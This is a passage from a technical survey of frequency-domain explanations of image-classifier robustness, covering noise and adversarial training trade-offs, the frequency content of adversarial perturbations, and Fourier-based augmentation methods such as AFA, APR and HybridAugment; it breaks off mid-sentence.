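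Kireev and colleagues also found that a network can overfit to one noise level. When all training images contained noise of the same strength, the network's loss was lowest on images with almost exactly that much noise and higher on cleaner images. Leaving half of each batch clean reduced the problem, even though the noise in the other half was stronger. Average accuracy on the corruptions rose from 80.5% to 85.0%.

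Keeping half of the training images clean turned the loss on motion blur into a gain, but recovered less than half of the loss on fog and contrast. On motion blur, accuracy was 79.1% with ordinary training, 72.0% with noise on every image and 82.2% with noise on half of them. The corresponding figures were 88.5%, 71.5% and 78.7% on fog, and 76.4%, 58.4% and 66.3% on contrast. Overfitting to a noise level can therefore explain the loss on motion blur, but only part of the loss on fog and contrast. This overfitting also matters less for the networks of Yin and colleagues, who varied the noise level and so included some nearly clean images.

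In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues obtained larger overall gains from noise on ImageNet than Ford and colleagues had. They started from a trained ResNet-50 instead of training a new network, tuned the noise level carefully and left half of each batch clean. They report that the benefit extended to corruption types absent from the training data. In a comparison by Saikia and colleagues, the version trained with speckle noise, which is stronger in brighter pixels, had an mCE of 68.3%, compared with 76.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

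AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, nearly avoided the loss on fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images but normalises the two groups separately inside the network. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 77.0% and left accuracy on fog almost unchanged at 88.2%, but accuracy on contrast still fell by about eight points.

The trade-off also appears in more recent work. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) tested several training penalties on a ResNet-18. The variant that gained about 14 points on noise fell from 70.8% to 64.9% on fog and from 53.8% to 49.7% on contrast.

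### Training on noise with the spectrum of fog

If a network becomes robust to the frequencies in its training noise, then noise with the spectrum of fog should make it robust to fog. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction. They measured how strongly fog changes each frequency on average, and built a random noise that changes each frequency equally strongly:

$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,U_{ij}, \qquad n_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{ij}^2)$$

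Here *U*ᵢⱼ is the single wave from the heat maps, *n*ᵢⱼ is its random strength and *σ*ᵢⱼ is the typical strength of fog at that frequency. The researchers then trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with this noise.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Training with fog noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

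The training had the opposite of the predicted effect. A general loss of accuracy could explain the five-point gap in light fog, but not its growth to 28 points in dense fog. The heat maps show that the network had become more robust to single low-frequency waves, so the training did not simply fail.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies. As evidence, they cite their filtering experiments, in which accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones. This may explain why training with low-frequency noise helps less than training with high-frequency noise. It does not explain why training with low-frequency noise made the network worse on fog, even though the same network had become more tolerant of low-frequency waves.

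A reviewer who assessed the paper by Yin and colleagues for the NeurIPS conference in 2019 questioned whether fog noise is a good model of fog. The benchmark's code gives reason for this doubt. If *P* is the cloud pattern, with values between 0 and 1, and the brightest pixel of the image has the value 1, the fog corruption is

$$C(X) = \frac{X + cP}{1+c} = \frac{1}{1+c}\,X + \frac{c}{1+c}\,P$$

At the highest severity for small images, *c* is 1.5, so the result is 0.4*X* + 0.6*P*. Fog thus blends the photograph with a cloud, and the photograph keeps only 40% of its contrast. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.2 and 0.8 and the cloud has a value of 0.7 at both, fog turns them into 0.50 and 0.74, which shrinks their difference from 0.6 to 0.24. Fog noise matches fog's average spectrum, but it would add nearly the same amount to both pixels and leave their difference close to 0.6, so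 it does not reproduce the loss of contrast.

This loss of contrast may also partly explain why ordinary noise training hurts on fog. Brightness is a low-frequency corruption too, but it does not fade a picture as fog does. Gaussian augmentation lowered the accuracy of Yin and colleagues' network on brightness by 2.5 points, about the same as on undamaged images. A network trained with noise may learn to ignore faint patterns of any frequency, because in a noisy picture they are mostly noise. In fog or at low contrast, all the patterns in the photograph are faint. None of these studies tested this idea directly. It could be true alongside the frequency explanation, which the filter experiments support independently.

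Results from Saikia and colleagues fit the idea. They took a network trained with AugMix and trained it further on pictures with changed contrast. The network improved on fog, frost and brightness, none of which it had trained on, and its error on undamaged pictures stayed at 11.8%. Training on one low-frequency corruption can therefore help with others, though the fog-noise experiment might suggest otherwise. But the benefit did not depend consistently on frequency, since the network also improved on some kinds of noise and became worse on blur.

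### More varied training images

The trade-off can be avoided. Yin and colleagues also tested AutoAugment, which trains networks on a mixture of image transformations that a search program chose for high accuracy on undamaged images, not for robustness. They removed the brightness and contrast transformations because both are also corruptions in the benchmark.

| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
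|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| mCE | 100% | 98% | 108% | 64% |

AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where it lost 2.5 points. It gained much less than Gaussian augmentation on shot noise, but its mCE is much lower because it had no large losses. The two methods differed little on ImageNet, where average accuracy over the twelve corruptions that Yin and colleagues could test was 58.8% with AutoAugment, 57.4% with Gaussian augmentation and 50.9% with ordinary training.

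Yin and colleagues conclude that more varied augmentation reduces the trade-off. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) similarly distinguishes augmentations that target one kind of damage, which show the trade-off, from those that mix several. In *AugMix* (2019), mixing random augmentations lowered the error of a ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10-C by 16.6 percentage points and improved results on every corruption at every severity.

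Variety may explain only part of these gains. Kireev and colleagues warn that the transformations in such methods may overlap substantially with the test corruptions. Removing the two transformations that share a name with a corruption doesn't rule this out, because others may have similar effects. The jump from 82% to 95% on contrast, with no contrast transformation in training, is a reason to check for such overlap.

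In another appendix experiment, a stricter test of variety, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the corruptions that they could apply to training images, then tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy rose on 12 of 13 corruptions, but by very different amounts. It rose from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast. On fog it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, a smaller gain than with AutoAugment, even though these networks had trained on reduced contrast and changed brightness. Training on many different corruptions is therefore not enough by itself, and the choice of transformations matters.

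The Fourier analysis did not predict which transformations would work. The NeurIPS reviewer considered the advice to use varied augmentation reasonable but trivial, and expected a method that chose augmentations by frequency. Several groups have since developed such methods. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that, in the heat map for AutoAugment, the network is less robust than the ordinary one at some frequencies. The benchmark would reveal this weakness only if one of its corruptions were strong at those frequencies.

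Saikia and colleagues reduced the trade-off another way, by averaging the predictions of two networks. They trained both with AugMix and a second augmentation method, DeepAugment, and added noise and blur for one network and contrast changes for the other. On ImageNet-C, the pair had an mCE of 47.9%, compared with 51.9% for two networks without this specialisation. Its error on undamaged pictures was also lower, at 22.7% against 24.0%. The comparison is fair because both pairs use the same amount of computation per picture, twice that of a single network.

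## Are adversarial perturbations a high-frequency phenomenon?

Adversarial training, like training with noise, makes networks better at tolerating high-frequency damage and worse at recognising foggy pictures. This might suggest that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency patterns, as many researchers have believed. According to *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020), attacks mainly target an image's high frequencies, and ordinary networks are vulnerable because they rely on those frequencies.

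If perturbations are high-frequency, removing the fine detail from an image before classifying it should remove the perturbation too. Several groups proposed doing this with JPEG compression, which stores high frequencies less precisely than low ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) traces the belief that perturbations are high-frequency to an assumption that they must be if people can't see them. Early successes with blurring and JPEG compression seemed to confirm the belief, but most of those experiments used CIFAR-10, and the defences looked much less convincing on larger photographs.

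### High compared with what?

Yin and colleagues measured the frequencies of adversarial perturbations directly. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for a perturbation for each test image. PGD is a standard method that repeatedly follows the network's gradient while keeping the total change small. They then averaged the Fourier spectra of the perturbations that caused errors. For an adversarially trained network, the average spectrum resembled that of natural images, with most of its energy at low frequencies.

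For the ordinary network, the text reports "higher concentrations in the high frequency domain", while the figure caption describes the perturbations as "uniformly distributed across frequency components". The two statements are compatible because the text compares the perturbations with natural images, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. Perturbations that are about equally strong at every frequency are more concentrated at high frequencies than those images are.

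In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a perturbation with a flat spectrum has less than 1% of its energy (9/1,024) in the nine lowest-frequency components, whereas a photograph has much of its energy there. The perturbation is therefore strong at high frequencies relative to the photograph, as random pixel noise is.

The result also depends on how researchers add up the energy. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* sums the perturbation energy of all waves of about the same frequency, whatever their direction, and reports that it rises towards high frequencies in every ImageNet network tested. Part of this rise comes from the summing, which favours high frequencies in the same way as the gradient measure of sensitivity does.

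### Why removing high frequencies is a poor defence

An average spectrum shows only where one search method found errors. The network may also be vulnerable at other frequencies, and the Fourier heat maps indicate that an ordinary network is sensitive to single waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore expect a search restricted to low frequencies to find errors easily, and JPEG compression would leave such perturbations largely intact. Their ImageNet heat map covers only waves of up to 31 cycles per image in each direction, out of a possible 112, but these are the waves that a low-pass filter lets through.

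Low-frequency perturbations need not be conspicuous either. Maiya and colleagues found that people could not see them in images from ImageNet and TinyImageNet.

In 2026, Wani and colleagues searched for adversarial perturbations of vision-language models, restricting each search to low or high frequencies. With changes of at most 3% of the brightness range per pixel, low-frequency perturbations succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and high-frequency ones on 82%. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which proposes a frequency-based defence for CLIP, reports that attacks limited to low frequencies are inefficient. Both findings could be right, because low-frequency perturbations may have to be stronger to cause an error, and a test that allows fairly strong perturbations would hide this difference. A defence would still need to handle low-frequency attacks that are inefficient but succeed.

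Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, measured how much low-pass filtering helps against adversarial perturbations. Their perturbations reduced the accuracy of several ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to zero. As they widened the filter applied to the perturbed images, accuracy rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell back to zero. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate width because narrow filters remove too much of the image and wide ones let through too much of the perturbation.

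Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. Their figures give little support for this, since 40% is far below the networks' accuracy on clean images. They also computed the perturbations for networks without a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could search for perturbations that survive it, so the 40% is probably close to a best case.

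Maiya and colleagues object to filtering experiments more generally, because researchers can't remove the low frequencies for comparison without also removing much of what identifies the object. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem in another experiment by combining some frequencies from the perturbed image with the rest from the clean one, which kept the picture complete. Accuracy fell gradually as they took more of the higher frequencies from the perturbed image, with no sharp boundary at which a filter could separate the perturbation from the picture.

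### Why single waves disturb convolutional networks

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, use the structure of convolution to explain why networks are sensitive to single waves. One example of a convolution is the earlier filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, in a row that wraps round.

| Input | Output | Change in strength |
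|---|---|---|
| Constant, (1,1,1,1) | (0,0,0,0) | × 0 |
| Slower wave, (1,0,−1,0) | (−1,−1,1,1) | × 1.41 |
| Fastest wave, (1,−1,1,−1) | (−2,2,−2,2) | × 2 |

The filter changes the strength and position of each wave but not its frequency. This is true of every convolution with a stride of one and wrap-around borders. If *X*[*k*] is the Fourier transform of the input, a stack of *d* such layers without nonlinear functions gives

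$$Y[k] = \lambda_k^{(1)}\lambda_k^{(2)}\cdots\lambda_k^{(d)}\,X[k]$$

where each *λ* is a layer's gain at frequency *k*. The gains multiply, so small differences between frequencies grow with depth. Ten copies of the example filter would amplify the fastest wave 1,024 times and the slower one 32 times. A perturbation of fixed energy changes the output most when all its energy is in the wave with the largest gain.

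In a colour image, this wave also has a particular mixture of colours. With a stride, aliasing makes several waves indistinguishable after subsampling, and the most harmful pattern is then a combination of those few waves.

This analysis leaves out the nonlinear functions in real networks, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by experiment. They added the same single wave to every ImageNet picture for all four networks and counted how often the predicted category changed. They then compared the wave's effect with that of random noise.

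| Added pattern | Largest change per pixel | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Random noise | 8% | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| Single wave | 4% | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Single wave | 8% | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |

The weaker wave changed about twice as many predictions as the stronger noise, so the effect depends on the pattern as well as its strength. Fully connected networks, which don't use convolution, had no comparable weak spots on most of the smaller datasets. This supports the structural explanation.

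Under this explanation, the harmful waves need not be high-frequency, because training determines the network's gain at each frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato call the idea that adversarial perturbations tend to be high-frequency "a common myth". On ImageNet, the networks they tested were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. On the smaller datasets, they also examined perturbations from a one-step gradient method and found most of the energy at the frequencies where each network was vulnerable.

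### Differences between datasets

Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same match between perturbations and weak spots using their gradient measure of sensitivity. This is expected, since PGD follows the gradient. Perturbations should therefore differ between datasets as sensitivity does. They also depend on the network. When Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks to be sensitive to middle frequencies, the perturbations moved to those frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also concludes that both the dataset and the network's own frequency preference shape the perturbations.

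Maiya and colleagues calculated which frequencies in a perturbation most influenced a ResNet-18's output. These were high frequencies for CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies for TinyImageNet and ImageNet. A VGG16 network and a different limit on perturbation size gave similar results.

Image size could explain such a difference. Sixteen cycles per image is the highest frequency that a CIFAR-10 picture can contain, but it is a low frequency in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Maiya and colleagues therefore shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them. They report that the pattern remained, which suggests that image content matters as well as size.

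In another experiment, they randomly removed 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, then tested the networks on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 can evidently work with much less low-frequency information, which is consistent with their greater sensitivity to high frequencies.

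More recent measurements also show that the frequency content of perturbations depends on the dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that perturbations against an ordinary ImageNet vision transformer have prominent middle frequencies and less high-frequency energy than those against the corresponding CIFAR-10 model.

### Small filters and shared weights

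In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020), Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues attribute part of the high-frequency energy in adversarial perturbations to the small size of convolutional filters. They argue from the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a pattern confined to a few pixels must spread over many frequencies. For example, the three-pixel blur (¼, ½, ¼) weakens waves gradually more as their frequency increases, whereas a filter as wide as the image could remove everything above a chosen frequency.

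To test whether this affects what networks learn, they hid a faint pattern in CIFAR-10 images, different for each category and limited to one frequency band. They adjusted its strength to make the task similarly difficult in each band. The table shows the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers and no nonlinear functions. Without the hidden pattern, these networks reached 35% to 41%, so a score near 40% means a network made little use of the pattern.

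| Network | Low-frequency pattern | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, shared weights (ordinary convolution) | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Filters as wide as the image, shared weights | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.4% | 41.2% |

Only the ordinary convolutional network, which has both small filters and shared weights, learned to use the middle and high frequencies well. Neither feature was enough on its own. The perturbations that Ortega Caro and colleagues found against ordinary convolutional networks also had more high-frequency energy than those against the other types of network.

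Vision transformers fit the pattern. On CIFAR-10, perturbations against them had more low-frequency energy than those against a ResNet-18 of similar accuracy. A transformer still shares one set of weights across all patches, and giving each patch its own weights moved the perturbations to even lower frequencies. Chen and colleagues similarly found that transformers are harmed most by low- and middle-frequency perturbations, and convolutional networks by middle- and high-frequency ones.

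The uncertainty principle explains why small filters respond to a wide range of frequencies, but not why a network would favour the high end of that range. A network would do so only if the images contained useful high-frequency information. Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the architectures on MNIST, whose handwritten digits contain almost no such information. Differences in which frequencies are useful may also explain why ImageNet networks are most vulnerable at lower frequencies than CIFAR-10 networks, even though their filters are equally small.

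Changing the architecture moved the perturbations to other frequencies without making them less effective. The attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network that Ortega Caro and colleagues tested, including the transformers.

### Perturbations against more robust networks

Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training moves perturbations towards low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues found a shift from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, the influential frequencies were already low to middle, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

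A network can also learn a low-pass filter. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial training of an already trained CLIP model shifted the filters in its first layer towards low frequencies, which weakens a perturbation before it reaches later layers. The training also made the first attention step depend much less on the input, so filtering was only part of what made the model more robust.

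Adversarial perturbations do not always simply shift from high to low frequencies as networks become more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* examines ImageNet networks trained to imitate activity in different areas of the human visual system, and several control networks. Perturbations against the more robust networks had a smaller share of their energy between 56 and 112 cycles per image and a larger share below 3.5 cycles, as the high-frequency view would predict. But they also had a smaller share between 7 and 14 cycles and a larger share between 28 and 56.

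The perturbation spectrum was most strongly linked to robustness in the band from 28 to 56 cycles, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Yet training networks to favour this band, which is the human channel, did not make them more robust. The spectrum can therefore predict very well which of these networks is more robust without causing the difference.

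## How is training data augmented in the frequency domain, and what does it gain?

Some frequency-domain augmentations add noise or single waves to the training images, and others combine the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another. On the standard benchmarks, both approaches make networks considerably more robust to common corruptions while reducing clean accuracy only a little. Longer training with ordinary image transformations improves robustness by a similar amount.

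### Adding noise and waves

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise inside a square patch of each training image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) places it between Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to the whole image, and Cutout, which blanks out a square. With a very large patch, it amounts to Gaussian augmentation, while very strong noise hides everything in the patch, much as Cutout does.

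For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the patches were 25 pixels wide and the noise level went up to 100% of the brightness range, compared with 10% for noise over the whole image. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) note in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that noise in patches avoids the usual loss of clean accuracy. This may be because a 25-pixel patch covers at most 61% of a 32-by-32-pixel image, so some fine detail always stays undamaged.

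Other methods include noise with a chosen spectrum in a larger mixing scheme. According to *HybridAugment++* (Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu, 2023), FourierMix, by Sun and colleagues, perturbs both the amplitudes and the phases of an image and penalises inconsistent predictions. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* adds frequency noise to AugMix.

Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA) adds single waves like those in the Fourier heat maps. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, define a wave's value at the point (*u*,*v*) as

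$$A_{f,\omega}(u,v) = R\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega + v\sin\omega - \pi/4)\big)$$

where *f* is the frequency, *ω* is the direction, and *R* scales the wave so that its squared pixel values add up to 1. For each training image, the program treats the red, green and blue channels separately:

1. It draws *f* at random between 1 and *M*, the width of the image in pixels, and *ω* between 0 and 180 degrees. All values are equally likely.
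2. It draws a strength *σ* from an exponential distribution, which makes weak waves common and strong ones rare.
3. It adds *σ* times the wave to the channel and cuts off any values below 0 or above 1.

Vaish and colleagues found the largest gains in robustness when the average strength of the waves was between 10 and 15. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a wave of strength *σ* changes the pixels by *σ*/224 (root mean square), so these strengths would be about 4% to 7% of the brightness range. Vaish and colleagues call the resulting images adversarial because they look unnatural, but the program draws the waves at random and does not search for harmful ones.

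Vaish and colleagues do not state the unit of *f*, but the formula makes sense if *f* counts cycles per image and *u* and *v* run from 0 to 1 across the image. If *u* counted pixels, a horizontal wave with any whole-number *f* would have the same value at every pixel. In their appendix, they also place the wave's Fourier components at a distance *f* from zero frequency, which fits cycles per image.

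With this unit, the range of *f* is twice as wide as it should be. A row of *M* pixels can represent at most *M*/2 cycles, and higher frequencies alias to lower ones. On a 32-pixel row, a wave with *f* = 31 varies as slowly as one with *f* = 1. By this reading, about 44% of the random draws exceed the limit in at least one direction. This probably does little harm, because the aliased patterns are still usable waves, but a high *f* does not always mean fine detail.

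The placement of π/4 in the formula is also odd. As printed, it is multiplied by 2π*f*, so the position of the crests depends on the frequency. Vaish and colleagues may have intended a fixed offset outside the inner bracket.

### Separate statistics for the altered images

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers. During training, these layers subtract a feature map's mean over the current batch of images and divide by its standard deviation. They also record running averages of these statistics for later use. Adding strong waves to images changes these statistics, so averages taken over a mixture of ordinary and altered images may fit neither kind well.

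AFA therefore gives each of these layers two sets of statistics and learned scaling factors. Ordinary images use the main set and images with waves use the auxiliary set, but both share all the filters. At test time the network uses only the main set. AdvProp, described earlier, separates clean and adversarial images in the same way. Transformers whose normalisation records no averages over batches need no second set.

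The network's loss is the average of two terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[L_{\mathrm{CE}}(\hat y, y) + L_{\mathrm{CE}}(y^a, y)\big]$$

Here *y* is the correct label, *ŷ* is the prediction for the ordinary image, and *y*ᵃ is the prediction for the image with waves. The cross-entropy *L*ᴄᴇ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 for the ordinary image and 0.5 for the image with waves, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.69, and the loss is 0.40. The network can therefore reduce its loss most by improving on the image with waves.

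Vaish and colleagues tested the two-part design on ResNet-18:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.2% | 73.7% | 68.9% | 84.7% |
| Waves, one set of statistics | 92.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 84.4% |
| Waves, two sets and two-part loss | 94.7% | 88.2% | 68.2% | 81.0% |

They attribute the improvement in the last row to the auxiliary components, but the full version also processed an ordinary copy of each image. The version with one set of statistics evidently processed each image only once, with waves added, since it needed no more computation than standard training. Kireev and colleagues found that keeping half of the images clean improves noise training even without separate statistics, so part of the gain may come from the ordinary copies.

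### Results and costs of adding waves

On ImageNet-C, AFA lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 68.0% and raised its clean accuracy from 75.6% to 76.5%. For a compact convolutional transformer, which combines convolutions with attention, mCE fell from 70.7% to 61.0% and clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 76.9%. The mCE of the smaller ResNet-18 fell by less, and its clean accuracy dropped by 0.7 points.

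The improvements were especially large for noise and grew with the severity of the corruption. Fourier heat maps showed greater robustness to single waves, particularly at middle to high frequencies, as expected after training on such waves.

A similar overlap affects ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark with ten further corruptions, including single-frequency patterns very close to the waves used in training. AFA lowered ResNet-50's mCE on this benchmark from 79.4% to 69.4%. It also lowered the mCE from 76.1% to 69.8% on ImageNet-3DCC, which imitates effects of three-dimensional scenes, and this gain is better evidence of general robustness.

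AFA takes twice the computation of standard training and 1.62 times the memory. AugMix takes three times the computation when it includes its consistency loss, which compares the predictions for three versions of each image. AugMax, which uses gradient steps to search for harmful mixtures of transformations, takes eight times the computation.

Vaish and colleagues combined AFA and AugMax separately with AugMix on ResNet-18. With the same consistency loss, the two methods had almost equal mCEs on ImageNet-C (80.4% for AFA and 80.6% for AugMax), but AugMax had higher clean accuracy (66.5% against 65.0%). With a simpler two-part loss, AFA improved to an mCE of 75.0% and a clean accuracy of 68.1%. Its large advantage over AugMax in this test therefore depended on the change of loss as well as the waves.

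### Why phase might carry an object's identity

Adding waves to an image changes its spectrum only at the frequencies of those waves. Amplitude-phase methods replace or mix the amplitudes at many frequencies at once but keep the phases, on which edges mainly depend.

*Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) explains this by treating each Fourier coefficient as a comparison between parts of an image. For a row of four pixels, the coefficient at *k* = 2 is the total brightness at positions 0 and 2 minus the total at positions 1 and 3. The phase records the sign of this difference, which shows which pair is brighter, and the amplitude records its size. In general, a coefficient combines two such comparisons, and the phase records their signs and relative sizes.

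A swap between two short rows shows the effect. Row A, (1,5,5,5), has a sharp dark spot at position 0, and row B, (7,3,1,3), has a softer bright spot there. Both rows are symmetric, so their Fourier coefficients are real, with a phase of 0 degrees if positive and 180 degrees if negative.

| Frequency *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Row of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | −4 | −4 | −4 | (1,5,5,5) |
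| B | 14 | 6 | 2 | 6 | (7,3,1,3) |
| Phase of A, amplitude of B | 14 | −6 | −2 | −6 | (0,4,6,4) |
| Phase of B, amplitude of A | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | (7,3,3,3) |

The inverse transform gives each pixel. At position 0, for example, all four waves are at a crest, so the third row's value is (14 − 6 − 2 − 6)/4 = 0. The row with A's phase still has a dark spot, but it now fades gradually into its surroundings, like B's bright spot. The row with B's phase has a bright spot with A's sharp boundary. In this example, phase determines which parts are light or dark, and amplitude determines how abruptly one changes into the other.

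### Amplitude-phase recombination

Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR) applies this swap to training images:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{A}(x_j)\, e^{\,i\mathcal{P}(x_i)}\big)$$

Here 𝒜 and 𝒫 are the amplitude and phase of an image's Fourier transform ℱ. The program shuffles the batch to pair each image *x*ᵢ with another image *x*ⱼ, then combines the phase of *x*ᵢ with the amplitude of *x*ⱼ and keeps the label of *x*ᵢ. Chen, Peng and colleagues call this version APR-P. In APR-S, the phase and amplitude come from two copies of the same image, each altered by a different set of random transformations such as rotations. APR-SP combines APR-P and APR-S.

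The aim is to make networks rely less on amplitude. As evidence that they rely on it too much, Chen, Peng and colleagues show an image of a revolver whose amplitudes come from an image of a jigsaw puzzle. People still see a revolver, but the network classifies it as a jigsaw puzzle. A few CIFAR-10 examples show the same effect. These examples show that amplitude can determine the classification, but not how often it does.

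They also trained ResNet-18 networks on images that lacked parts of the amplitude or phase information. Accuracy varied more when amplitude information was missing, so they concluded that networks rely more on amplitude. But this experiment measures what a network can learn from altered images, not what a network trained on unaltered images uses. Networks must use phase to some extent, because a cyclic shift changes only the phases but can change their predictions.

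Chen, Peng and colleagues also argue that common corruptions change the amplitudes considerably but hardly affect the phases. This is true of reduced contrast, which weakens every wave except the zero frequency by the same factor. The claim is less convincing for noise, which largely determines the phases of the noisy image wherever the photograph's own waves are weak, as they usually are at high frequencies.

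APR-SP nevertheless made ResNet-50 more robust to noise as well as to fog and low contrast. The table compares APR-SP's corruption errors on ImageNet-C with those of AugMix.

| Measure | Standard | AugMix | APR-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 79% | 65% | 55% |
| Defocus blur | 82% | 70% | 68% |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Fog | 75% | 67% | 49% |
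| Contrast | 79% | 58% | 57% |
| mCE, all 15 corruptions | 80.6% | 68.4% | 65.0% |

Unlike Gaussian augmentation, APR-SP improved robustness to both high-frequency noise and low-frequency fog. It did not help with zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object. AugMix was also more accurate than APR-SP on clean images.

Only part of the gain comes from swapping spectra, because APR-S also uses rotations and other transformations taken from AugMix. APR-P, which does not use these transformations, lowered the average error of four networks on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 19.7%. APR-SP lowered it to 10.0%, about twice the improvement. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the average error fell from 5.4% to 5.0% with APR-P and to 4.7% with APR-SP.

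### Mixing amplitudes for new kinds of images

Some methods go beyond common corruptions to the broader problem of recognising objects in a new domain, such as drawings after training on photographs. Xu and colleagues' FACT (2021) takes a weighted average of two images' amplitudes, instead of swapping them, and keeps the phase of one. *FOUND* (2025), which adapts the idea to object detection, describes the underlying assumption that phase mostly captures structure that stays stable across domains, while amplitude captures style, texture and lighting.

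Averaging the amplitudes of rows A and B with equal weights gives (15,5,3,5). Combining these amplitudes with A's phase gives the row (0.5,4.5,5.5,4.5), which is halfway between the original row A and the row after a full swap. The mixing weight therefore controls how much the style changes.

FACT chooses the mixing weight at random. In November 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, proposed setting it separately for each frequency according to the network's sensitivity. Their method works in four steps:

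1. Calculate how much the loss would change if the amplitude at each frequency changed slightly.
2. Subtract the average sensitivity and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Convert each result into a weight between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and limit extreme weights.
4. Use that weight for the other image's amplitude, and keep the original phase.

A frequency of average sensitivity takes half of its amplitude from the other image. The share rises to 73% at one standard deviation above average and falls to 27% at one below, unless the limits apply. The training images therefore vary most at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive, which should discourage frequency shortcuts. Mixing amplitudes can blur the picture and create artefacts, so the program finally blends in some of the original pixels from both images.

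Wang, Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over other general-purpose methods on four real-world datasets. The gains ranged from 2.1 points for recognising wild animals to 9.3 for classifying galaxies. On three standard domain benchmarks, the average gain was 1.9 points. These scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C, because the method trains on unlabelled images from the new domain, which is not allowed under ImageNet-C's rules.

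*PhaseAT* (2026) does the opposite for medical images. It searches for harmful changes to the phase, leaves the amplitude unchanged and trains the network on the results. It changes only the brightness of the image, which makes the search smaller and avoids colour artefacts. This is compatible with the view that phase carries identity, since a network that depends on phase benefits from tolerating small errors in it.

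### Combining frequency bands with phase and amplitude

HybridAugment combines the low frequencies of one image with the high frequencies of another. It blurs the first image to get the low frequencies, subtracts a blurred copy of the second image from the original to get the high frequencies, and adds the two results. The combined image keeps the first image's label. Yucel and colleagues report that using the second image's label instead severely reduced performance.

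HybridAugment++ also replaces the amplitudes of the low-frequency part with those of a third image:

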